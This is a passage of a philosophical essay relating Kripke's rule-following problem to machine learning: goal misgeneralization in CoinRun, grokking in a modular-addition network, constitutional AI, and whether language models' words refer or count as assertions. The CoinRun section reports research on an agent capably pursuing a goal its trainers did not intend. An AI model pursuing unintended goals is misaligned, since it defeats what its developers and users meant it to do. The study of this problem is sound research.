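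Ascribing something to a person can help bring it about, but that is different from making it true just by ascribing it. Kalis (2019), in *No Intentions in the Brain*, accepts that people use talk of intentions to regulate one another, but holds that an ascription is true only if a certain pattern exists independently of it. Charles intends to go to a party next week if, for example, he buys a gift, keeps the evening free and answers questions about the party as someone planning to go would. His friends may cause him to do these things by telling everyone that he is coming, but his doing them is what makes the ascription true. By the same standard, if the daughter had no word for dogs on the day she saw the cow, her father was wrong about her then, even if his remark helped her later.

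Zawidzki thinks that mindshaping makes people's minds alike when they would otherwise diverge in indefinitely many ways. But Kripke's sceptic could reply that a whole family might be alike in following some quus-like rule for "dog". The regulative view plausibly explains how people's dispositions come to match, but leaves open what gives the matching dispositions their content.

### When the learner gets only a score

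McGeer thinks that some creatures do not regulate themselves. A squirrel that runs up a tree when a dog barks is doing what a rational creature in its position should do, and any animal that failed to do such things would soon die. But the squirrel need only comply blindly with the norms of rationality, whereas people can put those norms into words, argue about what they require and try to live up to them.

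Much of the regulative view applies even to a learner that can do none of this. Correction can change what a dog or a network does, the change can last after the trainer leaves, and other people can then rely on it. People also often shape one another without ascribing beliefs or desires. *The Folk Psychological Spiral* points out that people also explain one another by personality traits, habits and social practices. A boy whose parents keep telling him he is tidy may become tidy without anyone mentioning what he believes.

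But a learner without language cannot understand the reasons that a trainer ascribes to it. Suppose two trainers watch a network play a video game, and one says that it is learning to fetch a coin while the other says that it is learning to reach the end of the level. If both would give the same score to every attempt, it makes no difference to the network which of them trains it. Two fathers who say "yes" and "no" to a child on the same occasions can still teach her different things if one tells her that dogs bark and the other that dogs have wet noses. A trainer's opinion about what the network is learning affects the network only by changing the scores or the situations in which it has to act.

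### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran an experiment much like this imaginary case. They trained an agent by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network so that it becomes more likely to act in ways that earn reward. In their game, CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. A program generated the levels, which were too varied for the agent to succeed by memorising a few routes.

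The trained agent reliably reached the coin. An observer could say that it wanted the coin or that it was going to the end of the level, and its behaviour in every training level fitted both descriptions. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

They also gave the agent levels with an end wall it could pass through, to test whether it was heading for the wall or simply moving right.

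| Description | Coin at the end, as in training | Coin moved elsewhere | End wall that lets the agent through |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wants the coin | Should go to the end | Should go to the coin | No clear prediction if there is no coin beyond the wall |
| It wants to be at the wall | Should go to the end | Should go to the end | Should stop at the wall |
| It moves right | Should go to the end | Should go to the end | Should carry on through |
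| What the agent did | Went to the end | Usually went to the end | Carried on through, all 114 times that it reached the wall |

A success rate alone could have hidden this by making it seem that the agent had half learned to want coins. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, its agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, since even an agent that ignores coins will run into some of them. The article suggests that the trained agent did slightly better only because it had learned not to die or get stuck. It did not seek the coin out, and kept moving to the right, past it.

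The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained may not have a single goal. One component, the actor, selected moves, and another, the critic, estimated how much reward was coming. Training used the critic's estimates to adjust the actor. Those estimates were highest when the agent was beside the end wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. Yet the actor's moves took the agent straight through the wall. Millikan and Neander disagreed about whether the content of a frog's state depends on the mechanism that produces it or the one that uses it, and someone who ascribed a goal to this agent would have to make a similar choice between the actor and the critic.

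Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test for when an agent has learned the wrong goal, as opposed to having failed to learn anything useful. It compares two hypotheses about the path τ that the agent takes. On the first, the agent is pursuing some goal R. The probability of the path is then

p(τ) = the sum, over all goals R, of p(τ given R) × η(R)

where η(R) is how probable the analyst takes each goal to be beforehand. On the second hypothesis, the path comes from a device that follows some fixed policy and has no goal. If the first hypothesis makes the path more probable, but the agent earns little reward in the new setting, it counts as capably pursuing the wrong goal. In a simple grid of squares, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent was goal-directed when it went to the place where its target used to be. For an agent that got stuck, the probability was 0.0674.

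This is close to a mathematical version of Dennett's intentional stance, and it shows what the interpreter contributes. The analysts considered only goals of the form "reach this square", so they could never have used the test to ascribe the goal "reach this square until next March and another one afterwards", however well it fitted the path. They say that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define. The test helps people choose between goals they already take seriously, but it cannot justify leaving out the others.

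Trainers can train against the unintended goals they have thought of. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, agents became much more likely to go for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent could find coins anywhere in a level after training in which the coin's position varied only within the rightmost 20%. So people who say "it wants the coin" can make this truer by noticing what else would explain the agent's success and adding levels where those explanations predict different behavior. The ascription then helps to change the system, because they use it to choose which levels to add.

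In levels that nobody thinks to add to the training, the network's own way of generalising determines what it pursues, just as the parrot's inborn way of generalising determined what it would call green. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. The training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered, so unless the trainers had a view about which object the agent should choose, it is unclear that it made a mistake.

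These experiments date from 2021 to 2023 and used simple games. They show that a network can capably pursue something its trainers did not mean to reward, but not how often this happens in the larger systems companies have trained since.

### A network whose every answer people can check

CoinRun can produce far more levels than anyone could inspect, but the network studied in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) has so few possible inputs that a computer can try them all. The network adds numbers on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. On this clock, Kripke's sum 68 + 57 comes to 12, because 125 is 12 more than one full turn of 113. The network is a small transformer, the kind of network that most language models use, but it handles no language. Each of the 113 numbers is a separate input signal.

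The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. It soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a delayed improvement "grokking".

By examining the network's internal weights, they worked out how it arrives at its answers. It converts each number into an angle, as if turning a dial. For a whole number k, which they call the frequency, the number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The network represents this angle by its sine and cosine, and then adds the angles of the two numbers by using a standard identity:

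cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

A similar identity gives the sine. For each possible answer c, the network then computes cos(w(a + b − c)). This equals 1, its maximum, when c is the right answer, because the dial has then come back to where it started.

A single frequency would not separate the right answer clearly from all the wrong ones. This network relies on five, and adds up the results. For 68 + 57, they compare the right answer, 12, with the wrong answer 20 as follows:

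| Frequency k | Value for the answer 12 | Value for the answer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.42 |
| Total, if all five count equally | 5.00 | 1.40 |

To two decimal places, the first frequency gives 20 and 12 the same score, but the second counts heavily against 20. The actual network gives some frequencies more weight than others. To check that it works this way, the researchers removed frequencies from its output. Removing any of the five made its performance much worse, while removing everything except those five improved it.

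Kripke's sceptic could always suppose that plus and quus start to differ just beyond the largest sum a speaker had done. He can't do this with the clock network, because it has no input for 113 or any larger number. A complete table of its 12,769 answers would show whether it gave 5 for 68 and 57, and would leave no untried pair on which it might be computing some other function. So a finite record of behaviour can settle which function this network computes, and people can read the answer off the table without consulting anyone's intentions or practices.

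The table would not settle which answers are correct. Suppose three of its entries differed from the true sums. One person could say that the network adds and makes three mistakes, and another that it perfectly computes a function that differs from addition in three places. Knowing the algorithm helps a little, because an analyst might find that those three answers come from leftover memorised material that interferes with the rotations. But to call them mistakes, she also needs the premise that the network is supposed to add. Its trainers settled that, as designers do for other machines. If a damaged chip made the network answer 5, calling that answer a mistake would also depend on what the network is supposed to do, which is Kripke's point about machines that break down.

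The complete table also doesn't determine the answers for larger numbers, because many functions defined for all whole numbers agree with clock addition on these 12,769 pairs. The trigonometric formulas would work for 200 as well, but the network has learned a separate angle for each of its 113 inputs, so it has none for 200.

It also does not settle what the inputs stand for. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that transformers that multiply on such a clock do so by turning multiplication into addition. On a clock with seven hours, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For example, 2 is 3² (9, or one full turn and 2) and 6 is 3³ (27, or three full turns and 6). Multiplying 2 by 6 therefore means adding the exponents, 2 and 3, which gives 3⁵. That is 5 on this clock, and so is 12, the ordinary product of 2 and 6. If people relabelled each input and output with its exponent, the same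 network would add, with no change inside it. What the signals stand for, and therefore whether the network adds or multiplies, depends on how people use them.

### What made the network add

Marking the network's sums was not enough to make it add, because memorised answers also satisfied the trainers' corrections. According to Nanda and colleagues, the network first memorised the training pairs. Between about the 1,400th and the 9,400th pass, it gradually shifted to using the rotations, while its performance on those pairs stayed much the same.

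The researchers argue that weight decay favoured the rotations. Weight decay keeps pushing the network's weights towards zero during training, and the rotations could perform the task with smaller weights than memorising needed. Without weight decay or some similar constraint, the networks in this experiment did not go on to generalise.

This resembles Lewis's proposal that a speaker means plus because plus is less gerrymandered than quus. In the network, though, the bias toward a simpler solution has a known physical cause, weight decay. The trainers chose to include it, but it is not a norm of addition, and nobody used it to mark an answer wrong. So the practice of correction explains only part of why this network answers new sums as people do. With enough training pairs, the delay disappeared and performance on the trained and untrained pairs improved together, so correction can explain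 more when more sums are marked.

### Whether the interpretation is unique

Networks can reach the same answers in different ways. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews evidence that changing the training settings can produce different mechanisms for clock addition. One simple type of network used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers on the clock, which would be 56 for a clock with 113 hours, while one-layer transformers used far fewer. The article argues that, described abstractly enough, these mechanisms share a single algorithm. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) provides similar evidence from a very different kind of network, one that generates images. Its study of clock addition with pictures of the numbers again found periodic features combined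 by trigonometric identities.

If two networks compute the same function by different methods, there is still a fact about which method each uses. A defender of ascription would instead need two interpretations of one network that fit it equally well. Some choices between such interpretations are harmless. For example, frequencies 14 and 99 describe the same waves modulo 113, apart from a change of sign, so choosing between them is like choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

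*The Discrete-Log Clock* examines networks that multiply. These networks had seemed to use nearly all frequencies at once, and earlier researchers could not find a tidy algorithm in them. The paper argues that those researchers were using a mathematical tool suited to addition. With the corresponding tool for multiplication, only a few frequencies matter. The networks were the same in both analyses, so the apparent disorder came from how the analysts described them. The second description is still better, because only it reveals how the networks produce their answers.

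Experiments that alter a network can decide between interpretations that its answers leave open, as removing frequencies did for the network that adds. The jay's keepers had no such test, since they could see only where it dug. These experiments are much harder to do on large systems. Nanda and colleagues say that their analysis took a great deal of manual work and that their measures apply only to small networks doing one task. Even if experiments left only one possible account of the mechanism, it would describe how the network turns some signals into others, and people would still have to settle what the signals stand for.

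### Training on written reasons

Language models differ from these networks in that people can give them reasons in words. In 2022 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a method called constitutional AI. A model generates an answer, a criticism of it based on a written principle, and then a revised answer. The developers train the model on the revisions. In a second stage, a model compares two answers using a principle, and its verdicts help determine the reward used in further training. Anthropic's later documents for its models also give reasons for many of the principles.

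What such a document says differs from what the training rewards. Suppose it tells a model to send people with medical questions to a doctor, because a doctor can examine them. If almost everyone in the training examples can see a doctor, the training will reward both a model that responds to this reason and one that recommends doctors whenever someone mentions an illness. A question from a sick sailor two weeks from port, whom no doctor can examine, would distinguish the two models, just as moving the coin separated two possible goals in CoinRun. Asking a model for its reasons would not replace this test, because it may have learned to state the reason without that reason affecting its advice.

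Unlike a trainer's silent opinion, the document can still affect the model if the developers include its wording in the training. A different reason then gives the model different text to learn from, even if the rewards stay the same. This is somewhat like the two fathers who gave different reasons with the same "yes" and "no". Dorsch (2025), in *Mindshaping and AI*, considers whether people could go further and turn a robot into an artificial person by mindshaping. He urges caution, partly because people would then have to look after its welfare as well as meet their existing obligations to humans and animals. But text that changes a model's behaviour does not necessarily become a reason for the model, just as a slogan that a child repeats does not necessarily become her reason.

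Arithmetic gives a cleaner test of whether a stated rule makes a model follow it. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) studied models that were almost perfect at adding numbers of the lengths they had trained on, but whose accuracy collapsed on longer numbers. They examined six ways of improving this. Many extended the range of lengths the models could handle, but a sharp drop remained. They conclude that neither explicit descriptions of the rule nor specially chosen data are enough to establish that a model generalises as the rule requires.

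The paper treats the drop as a sign that the models had not acquired the rule for addition, since someone who has the rule would get worse only gradually, through lapses of memory and the like. The drop is reasonable evidence for this, but it isn't conclusive, because an engineer might say, as with the eight-wheeled adder, that such a model adds but has run out of room.

Barman and colleagues also contrast a speaker, whose community goes on correcting her, with a model under test, which is checked only against a fixed record of past judgements. The contrast holds for a single test, but developers who find the drop can retrain the model on longer numbers, just as the CoinRun researchers could add levels with the coin elsewhere. They can do this for addition because they already agree on the sums. To correct the model's advice to the sailor, they would first need to agree on what the reason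 about doctors requires when there is no doctor on the ship.

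## Whether a language model's words mean what ours do

The sick sailor would probably read a model's advice as he would a doctor's letter, and take "fever" to mean fever. He can be right about this even if the model means nothing by the word, just as a notice can mean that the paint is wet even though it has no beliefs. Green's *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* distinguishes linguistic meaning (what a community conventionally uses an expression to say) from speaker meaning (what a speaker is trying to get across). For example, Green's neighbour might say "That deerhound is beautiful" to draw his attention to a wolfhound. She means the wolfhound, but the word "deerhound" still refers to another breed.

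Suppose a language model, asked about early fossil hunters, produces the sentence "Mary Anning collected fossils at Lyme Regis." Anning did so in the early nineteenth century, so the sentence is true if the name in it refers to her. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, points out that not everything that looks like language is language. On his view, a machine that happened to print these words by picking letters at random would not have produced a sentence of English. He asks whether a language model is more like that machine or more like a person. He leaves aside whom the model intends to refer to, and assumes that current models have no mental states of the kind people have.

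Koch's title alludes to Emily Bender and her colleagues, who called language models "stochastic parrots" and argued that the models' text has no meaning because it is produced without any intention to communicate. Hattiangadi, who distinguished correctness from prescription, also takes the sceptical side in *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, which she co-wrote. Green replies that Bender's argument fails to distinguish speaker meaning from linguistic meaning. If nobody meant anything by the sentence about Anning, it has no speaker meaning, but its words could still have their usual linguistic meaning.

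### A name passed on through text

Besides the quus problem, Kripke is known for a theory of how names refer. People introduce a name by pointing to someone or describing her, and others pick it up and pass it on. The name refers to the person it was first given to. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) quotes his condition that a person who learns a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person he heard it from. A woman who hears of Mary Anning and gives the name to her tortoise does not meet this condition, and when she uses the name for her pet, it refers to the tortoise.

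Speakers need to know very little about the person they name. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) describes an imaginary man called Luke whose only information about the mathematician Peano is a sentence saying that he proved arithmetic incomplete in 1931. It was Gödel who proved this, but Luke still refers to Peano when he repeats the claim. Sceptics about language models often cite Bender and Alexander Koller's thought experiment about a clever octopus that learns English by eavesdropping on people but has never been near a coconut. Bender and Koller say the octopus could not know what "coconut" means. Koch thinks this is a poor test of reference, and the example of Anning supports him, since we can refer to her even though nobody alive has met her.

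Applied to Anning, Koch's argument goes as follows:

1. Her parents named her, and other people learned the name and used it for her.
2. Some of them wrote about her, and developers trained the model on what they wrote.
3. The developers built the model to use words as the writers of those texts used them.
4. So the name still refers to Anning when the model produces it.

The third step has to replace the intention that Kripke required. Koch thinks speakers need that intention only when they first learn a name, and that afterwards they need only have no intention to use it differently. Kripke's condition excludes people who stop following the earlier use, like the tortoise's owner. Koch argues that a model cannot decide to stop following it, so the model's design keeps its use continuous with earlier use, as intention does for people.

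This is persuasive when the name has one bearer. But suppose a dentist in Leeds is also called Mary Anning, and the training text includes her website. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) argues that a photocopied word keeps its reference because a causal chain leads back to the original, even if nobody supervises the copying. It extends this to a simple program that picks each word based on what followed the preceding words in its source texts. In a language model, though, thousands of texts may influence one word. A defender of Koch could reply that the name traces back to the fossil collector if the model would have produced the same sentence without the dentist's website, but not without the texts about the collector. Retraining a large model to check this would be hard, but the answer would depend on the model's history, not on how a reader interprets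 the sentence.

### Grammar instead of history

Green considers Koch's third step needlessly controversial. Models represent words as long lists of numbers derived from statistics about text, which does not seem to be how people learn words. They also cannot look at a beach ball and call it red, and perhaps they cannot apologise or warn. In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch replies that he was describing what developers built models to do, whatever mechanism the models use. He adds that a person who could not apologise could still refer to people by name. Both replies seem right, but Green has a better objection, about intention. If a speaker told us that she had not intended to refer to anyone by "Barack Obama", we would doubt that she had referred to him, even though she had no conflicting intention.

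Green's alternative starts from J. L. Austin's idea of a phatic act, which is producing words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar. Green can say "Mbwa anabweka", which is Swahili for "the dog barks", without knowing what it means. As long as he treats the first word as a noun and the second as a verb, he has used Swahili words, and "mbwa" refers to dogs. Dust that settled on the floor in the same shapes would not be words. Green argues that language models have enough grammatical competence to perform phatic acts. On his account, the sentence about Anning therefore consists of English words with their usual meanings, and the name in it refers to Anning. His argument also covers words such as "at", "not" and "every", whereas Koch's covers only names and terms for kinds of thing.

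Koch objects that Austin required speakers to utter words *as* belonging to a language, which takes an intention. Someone who coughs and makes a noise just like "go" has not said "go". Koch also invents a name, "Buguhajorishka". If someone happens to have that name, he has not referred to her by saying it, even though his grammar is correct.

The invented name shows that grammar is not enough. It also suggests that when a model makes up an expert who happens to share a real person's name, the model's sentence is not about that person. Green could add that the words must come from the language, as "Mary Anning" in the model's output comes from English text, but this is very close to Koch's chain. The cough is less of a problem for Green than Koch suggests, because Koch lets a model's design replace the intention to refer to Anning and does not explain why the design could not also replace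 the intention to speak English.

### What the designers intended

Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, agrees that the sentence about Anning can be true but denies that a chain of communication connects it with her. In his view, training uses people's writing only as data about which words tend to follow which, much as someone could count how often "and" occurs in books of philosophy without caring what Kant meant. He thinks the model's sentences have meaning because its designers intended it to produce true and relevant answers, and succeeded. Similarly, a thermostat's display can truly show the temperature even though the thermostat has no intentions.

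The comparison with counting is misleading. A count of "and" is only a number, but the model produces the name again in new sentences because of how people used it in old ones. Wheeler supports his view with ChatGPT's answers to questions about how it works. He accepts that it cannot inspect itself, but thinks it repeats public documents accurately. Koch can accept everything in those documents, because they describe the mechanics of training and do not settle whether such training preserves reference.

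Wheeler's best example also suggests that the designers contribute less than he claims. He shares an email account with his son, and both are called Samuel. When their bank sends an automatic message to "Samuel", the name refers to one of them in particular, although nobody at the bank had either man in mind. But the bank's general purposes could not secure that reference if Wheeler had not once filled in a form and meant himself by the name. Similarly, the designers of a language model may never have heard of Anning, but the people who wrote about her meant her when they used her name. Wheeler partly concedes that the model depends on such writers, since he says that an accidental duplicate of a model, never trained on human writing, would not state truths.

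The designers probably do not have to aim at truth, either. A quiz company could build a model to write wrong answers, such as "Mary Anning collected fossils in Peru." The company would want this sentence because it is false, and it is false only if the name refers to Anning. The purpose that matters seems to be using words as English speakers do, which is the purpose Koch relied on.

The two views can disagree about whether a sentence is true. Wheeler thinks that ChatGPT treats names much like detailed descriptions. Suppose historians were wrong and Anning's cousin Jane collected all the fossils. If descriptions determined what a name refers to, "Mary Anning" in the model's sentence might refer to Jane, and the sentence would be true. On the causal theory, the name refers to Mary, so the sentence is false. A reader who learned of the mistake would surely call it false, as she would if she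 had read it in an encyclopedia.

### Inferential roles and regular use

Some philosophers start from how people use words together to explain meaning, rather than from a link between a name and its bearer. Durt, Fuchs and Froese (2023), in *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, argue that common patterns of language use contain much of what words mean, and that models can capture the statistical outlines of those patterns. They add that written words are only one part of language use.

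Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, apply Brandom's theory, which explains content by role in reasoning. They consider three relations between expressions:

| Relation | Example with Anning | What Arai and Tsugawa find in models |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | Her collecting fossils at Lyme Regis implies that there were fossils at Lyme Regis | Models learn such steps from patterns in text, without explicit rules of logic |
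| Substitution | "Mary Anning" and "the finder of the first complete plesiosaur" can replace each other | A mismatch, because models do not identify names by testing such replacements |
| Anaphora | In "She sold them to visitors", "she" picks up "Mary Anning" | The attention mechanism, which weighs how words bear on one another, links a pronoun to earlier words |

They conclude that a text-only model's words get their meaning from relations within language and not from relations to the world. In support, they imagine replacing every statement in the training text that apples are red with one that apples are rainbow-coloured. The model would then produce the false statement. But a child whose whole family lied to her about apples would also repeat the lie, and she would be wrong because her word "apples" refers to apples. The example therefore shows that a model depends on people for the truth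 of what it produces, but not that its words fail to refer.

Arai and Tsugawa also propose that truth, for conversational models, depends on agreement between the models and the people who rate their answers. If the raters consistently preferred "Mary Anning was born in Paris", that sentence would presumably become correct. Brandom resisted this result. In his theory, all the speakers can be wrong together, like the campers who took a man in a fur coat for a bear. His theory fits the sentence about Anning better if the relevant practice is that of English speakers in general, who would expect the raters to check where she was born.

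Janović and Babič (2026), in *Use Theory of Meaning and Generative AI*, turn to two other theories of use. Wilfrid Sellars, whose work influenced Brandom, described three kinds of transition in a language: from seeing something to saying a word, from one sentence to another, and from hearing a sentence to doing something. A text-only model makes only the second kind. Sellars also thought a learner can come to conform to a pattern because others reinforce it, without first knowing a rule. Janović and Babič think a chatbot's output fits this description, with a training algorithm in the role of the community.

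Paul Horwich explains meaning by regularities in how words are used, without appealing to norms. On his theory, a word means what it does because competent speakers tend to accept certain sentences containing it in certain circumstances, such as "That's red" in front of red surfaces. A speaker's word has its communal meaning if the same regularity explains her use of it. Janović and Babič suggest that, by this standard, most words in a model's output match their communal meanings almost perfectly. For example, a model readily continues a text with a statement that Anning collected fossils, but hardly ever with one that she ruled Rome.

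The difficulty is whether a model accepts any sentence. For Horwich, speakers accept a sentence when they reason and act as if it were true. Janović and Babič would count suitable behaviour as acceptance, but they hesitate to say that chatbots follow rules because, they say, a model revises its answer only when prompted and copes badly with irony and metaphor. These reservations apply better to a bare text predictor than to many current systems, which take in images, use software and often correct their own working before they answer. But even if no model accepts anything, the regularity Horwich describes among human speakers still settles what "Mary Anning" means in English.

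### Quus and learning from text

Barman and colleagues use the quus argument against any theory that lets past use alone determine meaning. Every use of "collected" in the training text is consistent with the word meaning collected when it describes events before next March and sold when it describes later ones. A model assigns probabilities to sentences that were not in its training text, but these are a good guide only if new cases resemble old ones, and the sceptic asks what justifies assuming that.

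Kripke aimed this argument at human speakers, so if it proved that a model's words lack our meanings, it would prove the same about our own words. Barman and colleagues accept Kripke's reply that a community's practice of correction settles which new uses of a word count as correct. That reply is about the words, so if the practice settles what "collected" means next April, it does so whether a person or a machine produces the word.

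Their experiments instead test whether models can form a general rule and apply it to new cases. One problem describes a woman who gets 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each, so she earns (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18. The researchers gave models letters for the four quantities and asked for a formula, which should be (a − b − c) × d. They then asked the models to apply their own formula to a matching problem about a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, keeps back 89 and 53, and sells the rest at $17 each, for a total of $3,485. The researchers used 214 such pairs and repeated the test with much larger or more awkward numbers.

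| Model | Solved the second problem directly | Solved it with its own formula | Same, with the most extreme numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 91.6% | 86.9% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |

The first two columns show that models with nearly equal scores can differ a good deal in how well they use a general rule. A model can also find the right formula and still get the wrong answer. Qwen3-32B found the correct formula for 191 problems and solved 181 of them with ordinary numbers, but only 90 with the most extreme ones.

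In another test, the researchers supplied a procedure for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked for every step. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90% for five-digit numbers to 39% for 35-digit numbers. Even for five-digit numbers, only 24 of its 90 correct sums had correct steps.

These results are good evidence that the models did not reliably follow the rules they were given. All ten were openly available models, generally weaker than the leading systems of 2026, and Barman and colleagues say that tools or training on intermediate steps might help. They also do not claim to have measured how models generalise in ordinary language. The results give little evidence about what the models' sentences meant. When Qwen3-32B wrote a wrong total, the researchers marked it wrong because the numerals had their usual meanings.

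### A parrot, a timetable and a pocket calculator

A passenger can learn from a printed timetable that a train leaves at 9.14, although the timetable understands nothing. In *Machines of Meaning*, Nunes and Antunes (2024) quote the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who says that the symbols in a book get their meaning from the meaning in our heads. The timetable's content is derivative in this sense, and much of what a language model produces could have content in the same way. One difference is that somebody at the railway chose to print "9.14", while nobody chose the sentence about Anning.

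A pocket calculator is more like a model in this respect. It may display "125" in answer to a sum nobody has done before, and the numeral still means 125, because the makers designed the calculator for people who use numerals that way. The makers also decided what each key and display stands for, whereas a model's developers did not specify the connection between "Mary Anning" and Anning, which comes from the training text.

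Suppose a trainer teaches a parrot to squawk "Mary Anning collected fossils at Lyme Regis" whenever it sees a seed. The parrot's sounds copy the trainer's words, so the argument about photocopies implies that the sounds keep the words' meaning. A visitor could correctly say that what the parrot said is true. The comparison with parrots therefore doesn't support the claim that a model's words are meaningless, though it may support the claim that the model means nothing by them. The model also carries on much more of the practice than the parrot does. When asked what Anning did with the fossils, the model will usually produce something about selling them, whereas the parrot only repeats its one sentence when it sees a seed.

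English speakers' practice determines what the sentence about Anning means and what would make it true, and the model contributes nothing to this. For the words on the screen to be that sentence, and not just letters that resemble it, they have to derive from the way people have used those words. An ordinary language model trained on English meets this requirement without needing a mind. Readers can sometimes make up for the lack of such a history. Green allows that people could give meaning to a pattern of dust by coming to use it as a sign, as they use constellations to represent bears and swans.

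The model must do more to count as following the rules for these words itself, such as correcting its own errors and extending a rule to new cases. The experiments with formulas tested these abilities. Relying on the model's sentences requires a different kind of evidence, that it is usually right about the subject. The sailor can understand the advice about his fever and still need that evidence.

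## Whether a language model has the beliefs and reasons ascribed to it

People who use language models often say what the model thinks, as well as whether its sentences are true. Suppose Ruth asks a language model that can run commands on her computer to delete an old budget file. The command returns no error, and the model writes, "The file was deleted." But the command removed only a shortcut, and the file is still in another folder. When Ruth later asks for last year's travel costs, the model writes that it cannot look them up because the file is gone. She tells a colleague that the model believes the file was deleted.

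The assistant's sentence is false whether or not the assistant has a mind, because English speakers determine what the words mean. Ruth's remark, however, is about the assistant itself. The assistant might be a speaker like Ana, who makes claims and answers for them, or it might be more like the jay, which answers for nothing but may still have beliefs that people can discover by interpreting it.

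### Whether the assistant makes claims

On Brandom's account of scorekeeping, a speaker must do several things that a notice or a timetable cannot. Current assistants do something resembling each of them.

| What a speaker does | What an assistant like Ruth's can do | What is in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Undertakes commitments | Says the file was deleted, and goes on as if it were | Whether the claim binds the assistant later |
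| Loses entitlement | Stops repeating the claim when Ruth shows it a list of her files | Whether it has lost any standing of its own |
| Repairs or withdraws claims | Apologises, finds the file and deletes it | Whether the withdrawal lasts |
| Keeps score on others | Tells Ruth that her new total conflicts with one she gave earlier | Whether it holds her to anything |
| Bears sanctions | Works under tighter limits after a mistake | Whether the limits are a sanction or a repair |

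Leighton gives an example of repair in *Do LLMs Speak?*. A user asks what Paris is known for, and the model mentions the Louvre. When the user says she meant Paris, Texas, the model apologises and describes a replica Eiffel Tower with a cowboy hat. But a model that accepts a correction in one conversation may repeat the mistake in the next, for example by naming Sydney as the capital of Australia again after accepting that it is Canberra.

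Many assistants now keep memories between conversations. Ruth's assistant could store a note that the command removed only a shortcut, and consult it next week. Leighton replies that retrieving an old statement is different from owning it. To own its past reasoning, a system would have to recognize it as its own, treat it as a constraint on what it says later, and take responsibility for resolving any conflict. Leighton thinks that current systems treat their old statements as more text to take into account, and don't treat conflicts with new ones as something they must resolve.

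It seems that developers could meet the first two requirements by making an assistant compare each new claim with a record of its earlier ones and either defend or retract whatever conflicts. Leighton would probably say that such an assistant still lacks self-awareness, but Brandom's scorekeepers check whether a speaker defends or withdraws what she said, not whether she is self-aware.

Memory also affects who the speaker is. The same trained network may serve thousands of people at once. If it tells Ruth that the file is gone and tells her colleague, in another conversation, that the file exists, it is not obvious that one speaker has contradicted itself. The speaker is probably best taken to be the assistant that Ruth deals with from day to day, including its stored notes. If someone erases the notes, only the company that runs the system can still be held to the earlier claim.

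A language model may be able to meet the requirement of sanctions even though nobody can imprison it, because the sanctions that matter most to Brandom change what an offender may do within the practice. Ruth can stop letting the assistant delete anything without asking, and she can restore the permission once it has shown her that it now checks for shortcuts. This is closer to barring someone from a festival than to mending a calculator, because the assistant can give her a reason to change her mind, though it may have no stake in whether she does.

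*Norm Participation Grounds Language* (Schlangen 2022) distinguishes conforming to norms from participating in them. A participant can appeal to a standard when challenged, and can also dispute the standard. If a friend calls a leopard a tiger, she can point out that tigers have stripes and leopards have spots, and he can ask who says so. Schlangen thought that the systems of 2022 only conformed. Current models readily argue about how to classify an animal in a photograph, so the difference is now less clear from their behaviour. His other reason for excluding them is that a system cannot suffer the consequences of what it says, and better performance does not change that.

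### The case against counting it as a speaker

Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, argues that training only adjusts a model to statistical norms about which words go together, even when people rate its answers. Adults who correct a child, by contrast, take her to have committed herself to something and to be answerable for it. Sambrotta calls a model's outputs simulations of assertion, or "degenerate speech acts", because they have the form of assertions but no agent has undertaken the commitment that an assertion involves.

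Sambrotta also rejects the more generous proposal that models make "proto-assertions" like those of a child who has partly learned to talk. He says that a model, unlike such a child, has not even begun to grasp norms of inference.

The contrast with training is too sharp. Someone who marks an answer down for contradicting itself is enforcing a norm of inference, even though the network receives only a score. The fact that a model predicts words also does not show that it does nothing else. Cappelen and Dever (2025) call this inference the "Just an X" fallacy in *Going Whole Hog*. For example, Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it does not follow that he is just a basketball player.

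Sambrotta's better argument is that a system can match a pattern of inference without being bound by it. But people's behaviour is also consistent with many different norms, as Ben's use of "bear" showed. To exclude models on this ground, Sambrotta has to say what people have besides their behaviour.

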